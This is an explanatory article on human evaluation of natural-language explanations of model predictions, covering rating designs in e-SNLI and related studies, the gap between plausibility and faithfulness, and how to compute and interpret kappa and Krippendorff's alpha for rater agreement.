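# Human Ratings of Natural-Language Explanations of Model Predictions

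## What raters are asked and what their ratings are meant to show

A natural-language explanation is model-generated free text that gives reasons for a prediction. The prediction is usually a label, such as "negative" for a film review or "false" for a claim. Other methods explain a label by highlighting words in the input, which limits the explanation to those words. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of explanation datasets, note that free text has no such limit and is generally easier to read. Researchers often evaluate natural-language explanations by asking people to score them, and many papers then offer high scores as evidence that the model is transparent, meaning that a user can see why it gave that label.

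Much of this work uses natural language inference. The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers write explanations for a standard collection of about 570,000 such pairs. One pair has the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck". The label is entailment, and the worker explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

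A model can produce the label and the explanation in either order, and Camburu and colleagues built both kinds. In the predict-then-explain version, a classifier picks the label, and a text generator then writes an explanation with that label as its starting word. In the explain-then-predict version, one network writes an explanation from the two sentences, and a second network predicts the label from the explanation alone. This is feasible because the explanations in the dataset are almost always enough to identify the label; a network given only the explanation predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time. Accuracy fell from 83.96% with the prediction first to 81.71% for the better of two explanation-first models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes these two arrangements and a third, which trains a single model to generate the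 label and explanation together.

The order in which the prediction and explanation are produced limits what the explanation can report. If the prediction comes first, the explanation cannot have led to the label and can at best describe what did. If one network writes the explanation first and a second network predicts the label from that text alone, the explanation does lead to the label, but it is still unclear why the first network wrote it.

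### How a rating study runs

In *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020) report a small study of a common type, run to find out whether their model's explanations were better than those of three other text generators. The model decided whether a restaurant review was positive or negative about a particular item, such as the staff, and explained its decision.

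They began by drawing 100 random reviews from the test set. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of human evaluation in language-processing conference papers from 2023 to 2025, found a higher median of 170 items, with a range from 10 to 23,040. None of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size, and 15% did not report the number of items at all. Some researchers keep only items that the model labelled correctly, but Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* that this may overestimate the quality of the explanations.

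Next the raters see the input, a label and the explanation. Zhou and colleagues showed the model's predicted label. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed the correct label instead, hid the other answer options and told raters to treat the label as correct even if they disagreed. In pilot studies they had found it hard not to mark an explanation down when they disagreed with the predicted label. In the truck example, a rater who thinks that a man can lean over a truck without touching it will dislike any explanation for "entailment", however well written. Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave the correct label to GPT-3, the language model that wrote the explanations. The drawback is that their raters were judging justifications of the correct answer, whether or not GPT-3 would have chosen it.

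Zhou and colleagues asked raters about informativeness, correctness and consistency. Wiegreffe and colleagues used a longer form. Raters first saw the explanation alone and judged whether it was factual and grammatical. They then saw the task and its answer, and said whether the explanation added anything not already stated there. If it did, they said whether the new information was relevant to justifying the answer, and if so, whether there was too little, enough or too much of it. Last, they said whether the explanation was acceptable overall.

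Scales vary as well. Zhou and colleagues used scores from 1 to 5. *Chain of Explanation* (2022), a study of explanations for why a tweet is hateful, used 1 to 7. In *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths* (2020), raters compared two explanations and recorded a win, a tie or a loss. Comparing is probably easier than scoring, but it measures only relative quality, so the winner may still be a poor explanation.

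Several people rate each item. Zhou and colleagues invited five graduate students as raters. Three is the most common number of raters in the papers that *Illusions of the Gold Standard* covers, though 23% of those papers do not report the number. Wiegreffe and colleagues hired crowdworkers at $15 an hour after a qualifying exam, on which the median score was 11 out of 18 in the first run. The workers spent about a minute on each long form. The researchers removed anyone who worked unreasonably fast, or whose removal substantially improved the agreement between raters, and had others redo their items. Removing raters for these reasons is understandable as quality control, but it also raises the agreement that the researchers report.

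The researchers then combine the scores, usually by averaging. Zhou and colleagues' model scored 3.87 for informativeness, 4.20 for correctness and 3.51 for consistency, while the next best system scored 3.48, 3.94 and 3.14. The rule for combining scores can greatly affect the result. Wiegreffe and colleagues counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three raters accepted it, and 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for commonsense questions passed. If they had required only two of the three raters to accept it, the figure would have been 77.9%.

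Researchers also report how much the raters agreed, often as a kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Zhou and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.51.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. By then, 46% used language models as judges. These models are often asked questions similar to those put to human raters, so it still matters what the questions mean.

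### Three explanations for the truck

Informativeness, as the word is used here, is how much an explanation tells the reader that bears on the prediction. Correctness is whether the explanation is true and justifies the answer. Consistency with the prediction is whether it supports the label that the model gave, rather than another label or none. An explanation can fail on any one of these and pass on the other two:

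| Label the model gave | Explanation | Fails on |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "If the first sentence is true, the second is true as well." | Informativeness |
| Entailment | "The man is wearing an orange vest, and people in orange vests always have a hand on a vehicle." | Correctness |
| Neutral | "A man who leans over a pickup truck is resting against it, so he is touching it." | Consistency with the prediction |

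The explanation that mentions the first and second sentences is true, and the label follows from it, but it only restates what "entailment" means. The explanation about vests gives a specific reason for the right label, but the reason is false. The explanation paired with the label "neutral" is a good argument for entailment, but the model answered "neutral".

This last case requires a wrong prediction. If the model's label is right, anything that justifies the right answer also supports the model's label, so an explanation cannot fail on consistency alone. A study that shows raters only correct labels, or keeps only correct predictions, therefore cannot measure consistency with the prediction separately from correctness.

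Informativeness and correctness are harder to separate. A strict rater could count a restatement as incorrect as well as uninformative, because it justifies nothing. Camburu and colleagues took this view when they checked the explanations in their dataset. They scored an explanation k/n if it mentioned k of the n arguments that the label required, and they counted it as incorrect if it only filled in a template such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]".

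### One word, several questions

Vague criteria are an old problem in research on generated text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, cites a study by Howcroft and colleagues of 165 papers that had rated text on 204 named qualities. The researchers reduced these to 71 distinct criteria and found that "fluency" covered 15 different things.

Studies of explanations also define informativeness in different ways. Zhou and colleagues define it as how far an explanation helps someone understand the model's prediction. *Chain of Explanation* defines it as how relevant the information is to why readers should see the tweet as hateful. *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction* (2021), which tested explanations on two postgraduate medical students, defines it as the amount of information in the text itself, and *Generating Commonsense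 Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths* counts only new information that helps to explain. Wiegreffe and colleagues complained that most earlier work combined added value, relevance and adequacy under informativeness, so they asked about each separately.

These differences can change an explanation's rating from high to low. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) measures informativeness by having raters read an explanation and then say whether the claim it concerns is true. In the truck example, the empty restatement would do very well on a task like this, because anyone who reads that the second sentence is true if the first is will name the label at once. A rater looking for new information would give it the lowest score.

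Papers also differ in what they mean by correctness. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) has raters answer "yes" only when an explanation is factually correct and justifies the correct answer well. This is close to the sense used here, but the paper classifies the question as a measure of plausibility. Zhou and colleagues define correctness as factual accuracy, and their example is that the word "good" before an item leads to a positive label. That looks more like a test of whether the reason fits the label, so part of what they call correctness is arguably consistency with the prediction.

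"Consistency" is the most troublesome of the three words because it has at least three senses. Consistency with the prediction is defined above. Consistency with the input is whether the explanation describes the input accurately. Zhou and colleagues mix these two senses. They refer to consistency with the model's prediction in their main text, but their appendix defines the criterion as whether the description in the explanation is true of the input sentence. Their score of 3.51 therefore probably measures fit with the review. In one of their generated examples, the reviewer complains that service was awful because the staff were overwhelmed, the label for "staff" is negative, and the explanation is that the word "unbearable" occurs shortly after the term. This explanation supports the label but is inconsistent with the review, which doesn't contain the word "unbearable".

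Consistency across inputs concerns whether a model's explanations of different predictions contradict each other. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that answers yes when asked whether an image contains an animal, "because there is a dog in the image", but no when asked whether a husky is visible in the same image, because there is no dog in it. They built a search procedure that takes an explanation, constructs a contradictory one and looks for an input that makes the model generate it. The search found 540 distinct contradictory pairs, starting from 9,824 test items for an explain-then-predict model. They checked 100 of these pairs by hand and judged 82% of the altered inputs realistic.

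A contradiction of this kind means that at least one of the explanations misdescribes how the model decided, or that the model decided badly in at least one of the cases. It does not show which, because the model may really have detected the dog when it processed one question and missed it when it processed the other. Raters who score one explanation at a time cannot notice when it conflicts with another, and even the researchers found no conflicts in three attempts at searching by hand. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, found that models with higher-quality explanations did not necessarily produce fewer contradictions.

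### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. It depends on the text and on what the reader already believes, and a reader can judge it without knowing anything about the model.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A faithful explanation may be unconvincing, since the model may have reached its prediction in a bad way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stress that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful, and vice versa. Their example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains a model's decisions. It will tend to produce explanations like those a person would write, but they are not guaranteed to match what the model did.

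The truck pair shows that an explanation can earn high ratings and still be wrong about the model. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu and colleagues cite a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that a network which sees only the hypothesis still gets 67% of the labels in this dataset right, because certain words tend to go with certain labels. Suppose a model labels the truck pair "entailment" from the wording of "A man is touching a truck" alone. The explanation that leaning over a truck implies touching it would deserve full marks for informativeness, correctness and consistency with the prediction, but it would be wrong about the model, which did not use the leaning. If instead the model had picked up a link between vests and entailment, the silly explanation about orange vests, which raters would rightly mark as incorrect, would be closer to the truth about the model than the sensible one.

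Some evidence suggests that ratings don't reflect whether a model would have given the answer it explains. In tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, GPT-3 chose the correct label for only 50.8% of the commonsense questions and 46% of the inference pairs. GPT-3 was also given the correct labels and asked to explain them. On most attributes, raters scored these explanations about the same whether or not GPT-3 would have chosen the label itself. The researchers concluded that the explanations were not faithful enough for real use. GPT-3 was not explaining its own predictions in this test, but the results show that a model can write an acceptable case for an answer it would not have given.

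Zhou and colleagues present their ratings as a sign that their explanations are relevant to the model's decision-making. In a closing statement on risks, they concede that the generator may produce whatever seems to fit the predicted label, which need not show how the model makes its predictions. They think their method partly avoids this problem because the classifier trains on the generated explanations. That argument rests on the system's design and not on the ratings from the five students, who saw reviews, labels and explanations but not the model's workings. All such studies therefore face the question of whether their ratings measure plausibility or faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement can measure only plausibility.

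## How agreement between raters is measured and read

Ratings are of little use if an explanation's score depends mostly on who rated it. Researchers therefore report inter-rater agreement, such as the kappa of 0.51 for Zhou and colleagues' five graduate students. Such a number depends partly on which statistic the researchers chose and how many of the explanations were good, though readers tend to treat it as a grade for the study.

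### Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but raters can agree by luck or habit. The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes on measurement in health, gives an invented example in which observer A answers "yes" to 20 items out of 100. Observers B and C each agree with A on 80 items, but C answers "no" to everything and would have reached 80% agreement without looking at the items.

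Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this. Suppose two raters each say whether 100 explanations are acceptable:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Rater A: no | 7 | 40 | 47 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Raters A and B both say yes to 45 of the 100 explanations and both say no to 40, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall rate of "yes" but answered at random. Rater A says yes to 53% and rater B to 52%, so by chance both would say yes to 0.53 × 0.52 = 0.2756 of the explanations and both would say no to 0.47 × 0.48 = 0.2256. These add up to a chance agreement of 0.5012.

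That leaves 1 − 0.5012 = 0.4988 as the most that any raters with these totals could add to chance. These two added 0.85 − 0.5012 = 0.3488. Kappa is what they added as a share of what was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.3488 / 0.4988 ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. In the York example, kappa is 0.37 for observers A and B and exactly 0 for observers A and C.

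### When most explanations are good

Now give the same raters another 100 explanations, from a model that writes better ones:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: no | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The raters again agree on 85 explanations, and the 15 disagreements split the same way. But chance agreement is now 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812, and kappa is 0.0688 / 0.2188, or about 0.31.

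Kappa is lower in the lopsided table because raters who say yes to nearly everything will agree on most items by chance. In the balanced table, the 15 disagreements make up 30% of the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement. That gap is much smaller in the lopsided table, so the same 15 disagreements make up 69% of it.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in their survey of agreement statistics, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, also point out that when one answer is rare, kappa mostly reflects how well the raters agree on that answer. In the lopsided table, both raters rejected only 5 of the 20 explanations that at least one of them rejected.

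Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described it as a paradox that agreement can be high while kappa is low. Artstein and Poesio reply that the low value is justified. Reliable raters can tell the categories apart, but when one category is very common, raters who aren't telling them apart will still agree most of the time. If two raters each say yes to 95% of items at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, so 90% agreement would be worse than chance.

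The low value may be justified, but it makes kappas from different studies hard to compare. The University of York notes derive a formula for two raters who each have the same fixed probability of being right on every item. If that probability is 90%, they agree on 82% of items no matter how many explanations are good. By the formula, their kappa is 0.64 when half of the explanations are good, 0.39 when 90% are and 0.25 when 95% are. Equally careful raters will therefore produce a lower kappa for a model that gives more good explanations. Researchers who add bad explanations to the sample will get a higher kappa than they would from the model's ordinary output.

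How much a low kappa matters depends on what a paper claims. The totals of 88 and 87 in the lopsided table fit well with a claim that somewhat under 90% of explanations are acceptable, although two people ticking boxes at random at those rates would produce the same totals. But agreement on 5 out of 20 is poor if the paper claims to identify which explanations are bad, for instance because the researchers want to filter them out.

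Kappa can also be higher when one rater is clearly more lenient than the other, even if they agree equally often. Suppose that all 15 disagreements in the lopsided table run the same way, so that rater A accepts 95 explanations and rater B only 80. They still agree on 85, but kappa rises from 0.31 to 0.35. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, for a given level of observed agreement, kappa is lower when the raters' totals are similar than when they differ.

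Artstein and Poesio explain this result by comparing the raters to two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. The two will seldom agree, but when they do, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. To judge whether other raters would reproduce the scores, however, Artstein and Poesio recommend statistics that pool all the raters' answers before estimating chance agreement. With pooling, the coefficient for the lopsided table is 0.31 regardless of the direction of the disagreements.

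### Ordered scales and larger panels

Cohen's original kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort items into unordered categories. On a five-point scale, it counts ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5.

Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, takes the order of the scores into account. The researcher gives each kind of disagreement a weight, and kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. Linear weights grow with the number of steps between two scores, and quadratic weights grow with the square of that number.

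The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. In an example from the York notes, a family doctor and a health visitor each rated the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa was 0.13 unweighted, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Merging "poor" with "fair" and "good" with "excellent" raised unweighted kappa to 0.31. The notes advise researchers to fix the weights in advance and state them, and their author suspects that most people use their software's default.

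Fleiss' kappa (1971) measures agreement among more than two raters. For each explanation, the researcher calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. If two raters out of three say yes, one pair in three agrees, so that explanation scores 0.33. The average over all explanations is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is calculated from all the raters' answers pooled. If 30% of all answers are yes and 70% are no, it is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

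Artstein and Poesio point out that, because of the pooling, Fleiss' kappa is an extension of an older statistic, Scott's pi, and that calling it kappa has confused people. The numerical difference is usually small and shrinks as the number of raters grows. Fleiss' kappa also counts all disagreements alike, so it suits yes-or-no questions better than five-point scales. It has the same trouble with skewed ratings. Falotico and Quatto (2015), in *Fleiss' Kappa statistic without paradoxes*, note that it can come out lower than expected when raters agree strongly.

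Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these statistics. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and allows for missing ratings, which is useful because crowdworkers often rate only some of the items. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For unordered labels, any two different labels are equally far apart, and alpha is then almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For numerical scores, the usual distance is the squared difference.

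Switching to alpha does not solve the problem of skewed ratings, since alpha is 0.32 for the lopsided table. The same ratings can also have different alphas, depending on which distance researchers choose.

For five raters using a five-point scale, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, the natural choice would be alpha with a distance that respects the order of the scores. An average of weighted kappas over all pairs of raters would also be reasonable. A figure of 0.51 would be fairly impressive for such a scale if it were unweighted, because every 4 against a 5 would have counted as a full disagreement, but much less impressive if it used quadratic weights.

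### What counts as a good value

Most papers that put a word to their kappa take it from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

The statisticians Landis and Koch labeled ranges of kappa so they could consistently describe agreement in one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same category for 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans. Landis and Koch called the divisions between the ranges "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that one example.

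Researchers still use these words for ranges of kappa, but without the original caveat. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort people's explanations of driving decisions into 32 categories. They describe a kappa of 0.91 between the models' labels and human ones as "almost perfect". The York notes reprint the bands but replace "substantial" with "good", which sounds like a recommendation even though the values are the same.

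Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for content analysis, was stricter. According to Artstein and Poesio, researchers took from his 1980 book the rule that values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. He later wrote that even 0.8 "is a pretty low standard".

One set of thresholds rates Zhou and colleagues' 0.51 as moderate agreement, the balanced table's 0.70 as substantial and the lopsided table's 0.31 as fair. Under the other set, 0.70 is barely usable, and 0.51 and 0.31 are too low for even a tentative conclusion. Both sets are conventions, and Artstein and Poesio concede that deciding what counts as adequate agreement is "little more than a black art". Neither set allows for skewed ratings, so the two tables get different labels even though their raters agreed equally often.

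Researchers can be imprecise when reporting these figures, as Xu, Hu and Jiang (2024) are in *Large Language Models Are Active Critics in NLG Evaluation*. Their Active-Critic system uses a language model to score generated text and explain each score. Three people judged the explanations for 150 news summaries. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an explanation was clear and whether it matched the score, and rated overall usefulness from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues write that they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, but in the next sentence they report a different statistic, a "0.6534 Kappa coefficient", and call it substantial agreement.

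The slip may hardly change the number for the yes-or-no questions, since alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly equal there. But it does change how the agreement is interpreted, because Landis and Koch call a kappa of this size "substantial", while an alpha of 0.6534 is just below the 0.67 that Krippendorff's rule requires for tentative conclusions.

A single coefficient for the whole set of questions is also hard to interpret, because their scales are so different and the answers so skewed. The share of "yes" answers ranged from 85% to nearly 100%, and for clarity it averaged 98.8%. At that rate, chance agreement is about 97.6%. Raters would have to agree on about 99.2% of the explanations to reach a coefficient of 0.65, so a few accidental clicks could change the coefficient considerably.

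### Is low agreement a fault?

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) found low agreement between raters and defended it. They studied ten real question-answering systems and five artificial ones, which combined correct or random answers with correct, random or excessive evidence. The explanations were sentences the systems had selected from Wikipedia articles, not generated text. For each system, five crowdworkers each rated 25 answers.

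The workers said whether the answer was correct. On seven-point scales, they also rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct (utility) and whether it helped them understand how the model had come up with the answer. Schuff and colleagues call this last quality consistency, a word that also has other senses. Weighted kappa was 0.42 for correctness, 0.30 for utility and 0.33 for consistency. Standard deviations were 1.88 for utility and 2.13 for consistency, which are large for a seven-point scale.

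Schuff and colleagues accept that people usually read such values as a sign of poor annotation, but they argue that their study had a different purpose. Annotators produce labels that others will rely on, so the labels need to be right. Schuff and colleagues wanted to know how automatic scores relate to people's subjective ratings, including the noise in them, because they think human assessment of an explanation consists of those ratings. They also argue that the quality of an explanation depends on the reader's goals and background knowledge. If so, readers should differ, and a method that made them all agree would hide real differences between them. Suitable statistics can still allow a fair comparison of whole systems when individual ratings are noisy.

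Their results support that last point where the differences are large. Correct answers averaged 6.2 for utility with the correct supporting sentences and 2.4 with random sentences, a gap large enough to be credible even without a high kappa.

Small differences between systems are less reliable. Seven of the ten real systems averaged between 6.1 and 6.3. With a standard deviation of 1.88, the average of 125 independent ratings has a standard error of about 0.17, but these ratings came from only five people per system, so the true error is probably larger. Each worker also saw only one system, so five harsh workers could lower a system's average, and a reader could not tell from the average alone whether the workers or the system caused the low score.

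The opposite view comes from content analysis. Artstein and Poesio argue that if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the rating scheme does not suit the material. The remedy is better procedure, so Krippendorff asks for at least three raters, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently and follow step-by-step written instructions fixed before rating begins. On this view, close colleagues make bad raters because they may agree by knowing the purpose of the research rather than by following the instructions.

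Schuff and colleagues' own study provides some evidence for this view. One participant commented, "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true." Someone else might well start from the opposite assumption, and the two could then rate an explanation differently even though they had the same opinion of it. Schuff and colleagues suggest that rewording the question could help.

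An example from the York notes also suggests that answers can vary without a difference of opinion. Researchers asked schoolchildren in Derbyshire the same questions in both a questionnaire and an interview. Kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.80 for whether the child had ever smoked, but only 0.10 for whether the child had coughed during the day or at night since Christmas. Each child was reporting on the same cough both times, so the low agreement came from the difficulty of answering the question consistently rather than from taste.

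Researchers who collect ratings of explanations could show some items to the same rater twice. If raters repeat their own scores but differ from one another, the disagreement probably reflects real differences between readers, but it is mostly noise if they can't repeat their own scores.

Which view is right seems to depend on the criterion. Correctness is largely a matter of fact. For example, it is false that people in orange vests always have a hand on a vehicle, so a rater who accepts that explanation has made a mistake that better instructions might prevent. Informativeness and plausibility depend more on the reader, since an explanation that is new to one person may be obvious to another. Training raters to a common standard on these two criteria would raise kappa, but partly by replacing their reactions with the researchers'. Removing raters because they lower agreement, as Wiegreffe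 and colleagues did, carries the same risk.

By this reasoning, Schuff and colleagues' defence is weakest for the agreement of 0.42 on whether an answer was correct, because correctness is not a matter of taste. Two other features of the study could also help explain the low figure. The researchers asked workers to rely only on the system's explanation and not to look the answer up. For most of the systems, workers also judged most of the answers correct, which lowers kappa, as in the lopsided table.

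Perfect agreement does not make ratings valid. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share a prejudice. Similarly, raters who all find an explanation convincing may all be wrong about why the model made its prediction.

### What a paper should report

A paper should name the statistic it used, with the weights or distance, and give a separate value for each question. It should also show how the ratings were distributed, ideally in a full table like the two above. Readers can use the table to calculate the percentage agreement and chance agreement, and to see whether a low kappa comes from careless raters or a shortage of bad explanations.

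A confidence interval matters as well, because kappa can be very imprecise. The York notes give an approximate standard error, in which p is observed agreement, pₑ is chance agreement and n is the number of items:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p) / (n(1 − pₑ)²) ]

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa. It is 0.56 to 0.84 for the balanced table and −0.01 to 0.63 for the lopsided one. In the lopsided table, 85% agreement on 100 explanations is therefore compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to what Landis and Koch would call substantial agreement.

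Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping for alpha, and Falotico and Quatto suggest it for Fleiss' kappa. In bootstrapping, a computer redraws the sample at random many times and recalculates the statistic each time. Cicchetti and Fleiss found by simulation that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the size of the scale (*Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*).

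A significance test is a poor substitute for an interval because it usually shows only whether agreement is better than chance, which Cohen called trivial to know. The lopsided table barely passes such a test at the 5% level (one-sided), although its interval includes zero.

Readers also need to know how many raters there were, how the researchers chose and trained them, what the instructions said and whether the researchers excluded anyone's ratings. For the lopsided table, one sentence is enough to report the statistics: Cohen's kappa was 0.31 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.63) for two raters judging 100 explanations, of which one rater accepted 88 and the other 87.

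## Correctness in the e-SNLI and RExC experiments

When Camburu and colleagues introduced e-SNLI, they graded their models' explanations by hand, and this became the usual practice for the dataset. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), later papers draw 50 to 100 of the human explanations at random and compare them by hand with the system's.

### Counting the required arguments

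The researchers used the same k/n scores as for the human explanations, giving partial credit for mentioning some of the required arguments. The truck pair requires only one argument, that leaning over a truck implies touching it. Another pair requires three. Its premise is that three young men in hoods are standing in the middle of a quiet street facing the camera, and its hypothesis is that three hood-wearing people pose for a picture. One model correctly answered "entailment" but explained only that three young men are people, so its explanation scored 0.33.

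In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) specifies that partial scores apply only to entailment. For neutral and contradictory pairs, one correct argument earns full marks. This makes sense because a hypothesis follows from a premise only if every part of it does, while a single conflict is enough for a contradiction. But it also makes full marks harder to earn for entailment. In a sample of 1,000 explanations by crowdworkers, the error rate was 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs.

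Template explanations again scored 0, even if they were true. The researchers listed 56 such templates, by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count, and collected new explanations to replace any that came within ten characters of a template. This affected 11% of the dataset. Wiegreffe and Marasović doubt that all template-like explanations are uninformative. Even after the clean-up, the explanations in e-SNLI largely follow 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y", and they think some structure is natural to the task. Camburu counted paraphrasing as an error, though she concedes in her thesis that it is not strictly one when the hypothesis nearly repeats the premise, since there is little to explain. A low score on this scale can therefore mean that an explanation is false, incomplete or uninformative.

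### Why the researchers graded by hand

The alternative to human rating was BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Camburu and colleagues had three human explanations for every test item, so they could check how well people do on this measure. The third explanation scored only 22.51 against the other two. Two people can give the same reason in different words, or different reasons that are both good.

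The model that predicted the label first got 22.40, almost the same as the human score. By BLEU it explained about as well as a person, but the researchers' own grading was much less flattering:

| Model | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 24.14 | 49.80% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |

Attention lets the generator use individual words of the two sentences as it produces an explanation. The model with attention had a BLEU score well above the human score, but more than a third of its graded explanations were wrong or incomplete.

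Later studies also found a weak link between automatic scores and human ratings. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran a large crowdsourcing study on e-SNLI and found that even large differences in automatic scores did not show up in people's ratings of correctness. This is probably partly because the automatic scores measure the wrong thing and partly because crowdworkers are not very sensitive to real differences.

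### What the three percentages cover

Camburu and colleagues calculated the percentages of correct explanations from the first 100 test items, leaving out those the model had labelled wrongly. The label-first model labelled 80 items correctly, and 34.68% is its score on those 80. If the wrongly labelled items counted as zero, it would score about 28 out of 100. The paper is ambiguous about the explanation-first models, but a table in Camburu's thesis shows the same rule used for all three models.

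The improvement from 34.68% to 64.27% may not be due only to the order of explanation and prediction, because the models also differ in other ways. The researchers picked the label-first model for its label accuracy, but trained and picked the explanation generators of the other two only for their explanations. Adding attention then raised the score by 14.5 points without changing the order. The samples are also small, at about 80 items, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Only the gap between the first model and the last is clearly larger than chance would explain.

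The grading is hard to check because the researchers report no second grader or agreement statistic. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) provide a partial check in *NILE*. They rebuilt the explanation-first model with newer language models and asked five people, none of them experts in language processing, whether its explanations for the same 100 items were correct. The rebuilt model got 77 labels right. On average, the raters accepted 71.2 of its explanations, or 92% of those with a correct label. All five accepted only 59, or 77%, so they must have disagreed on at least 16 items. Some of the rise from 64% to 92% surely reflects a better generator, but these raters also gave yes-or-no answers instead of counting arguments, and nobody has separated the two effects.

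### The hypothesis-only control

Camburu and colleagues conclude that when an explanation-first model gets a label right, there is more reason to trust that it did so for the right reasons. Correctness grades alone cannot support this conclusion, because it is about faithfulness. They also offer a control experiment as evidence.

The control relies on words in the hypotheses that hint at the label, such as "sleeping" for contradiction and "outdoors" for entailment. Camburu and colleagues trained two networks with the same kind of encoder on the hypothesis without the premise, one to predict the label and the other to generate an explanation. On the first 100 test items, the first network got 66 labels right, but the second scored only 6.83 for its explanations. The researchers infer that correct explanations are about ten times harder to produce from spurious cues than correct labels.

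The factor of ten is too high as a measure of what the cues contribute. Explanations were hard for these models even with both sentences available, since the label-first model got 80 labels right but earned only about 28 points for explanations. Guessing at random would also get about 33 labels right and practically no explanations. A fairer comparison is the share of performance that remains without the premise. That share is more than four-fifths for labels (66 out of 80) and about a quarter for explanations (6.83 out of 28). If the baseline is the simpler explanation-first model, and it also got about 80 labels right, the share for explanations is about a sixth. The control still supports the researchers' inference, but less strongly than the factor of ten suggests.

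Another reason for the low score is that a good explanation of the truck pair has to mention leaning, and that word occurs only in the premise. A generator that never sees the premise lacks this information, however well it reasons.

The control suggests that a generator needs the premise to write a correct explanation, but it doesn't show that the label also came from the premise. Ordinary models receive the premise, so in the label-first model the classifier could still rely on a telltale word while the generator used both sentences to write a correct explanation.

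The explanation-first design looks safer because the second network receives only the explanation, and it could recover the label from 96.83% of the human-written ones. But Kumar and Talukdar point out that explanations for different labels also differ in form. "Just because ... doesn't mean ..." signals "neutral" whatever fills the gaps. A cue in the hypothesis might lead the generator to "neutral", so that it begins with "just because" and fills in the rest. The label would then pass through the explanation, but the second network would need only the opening words, and the stated reason would play no part in choosing the label.

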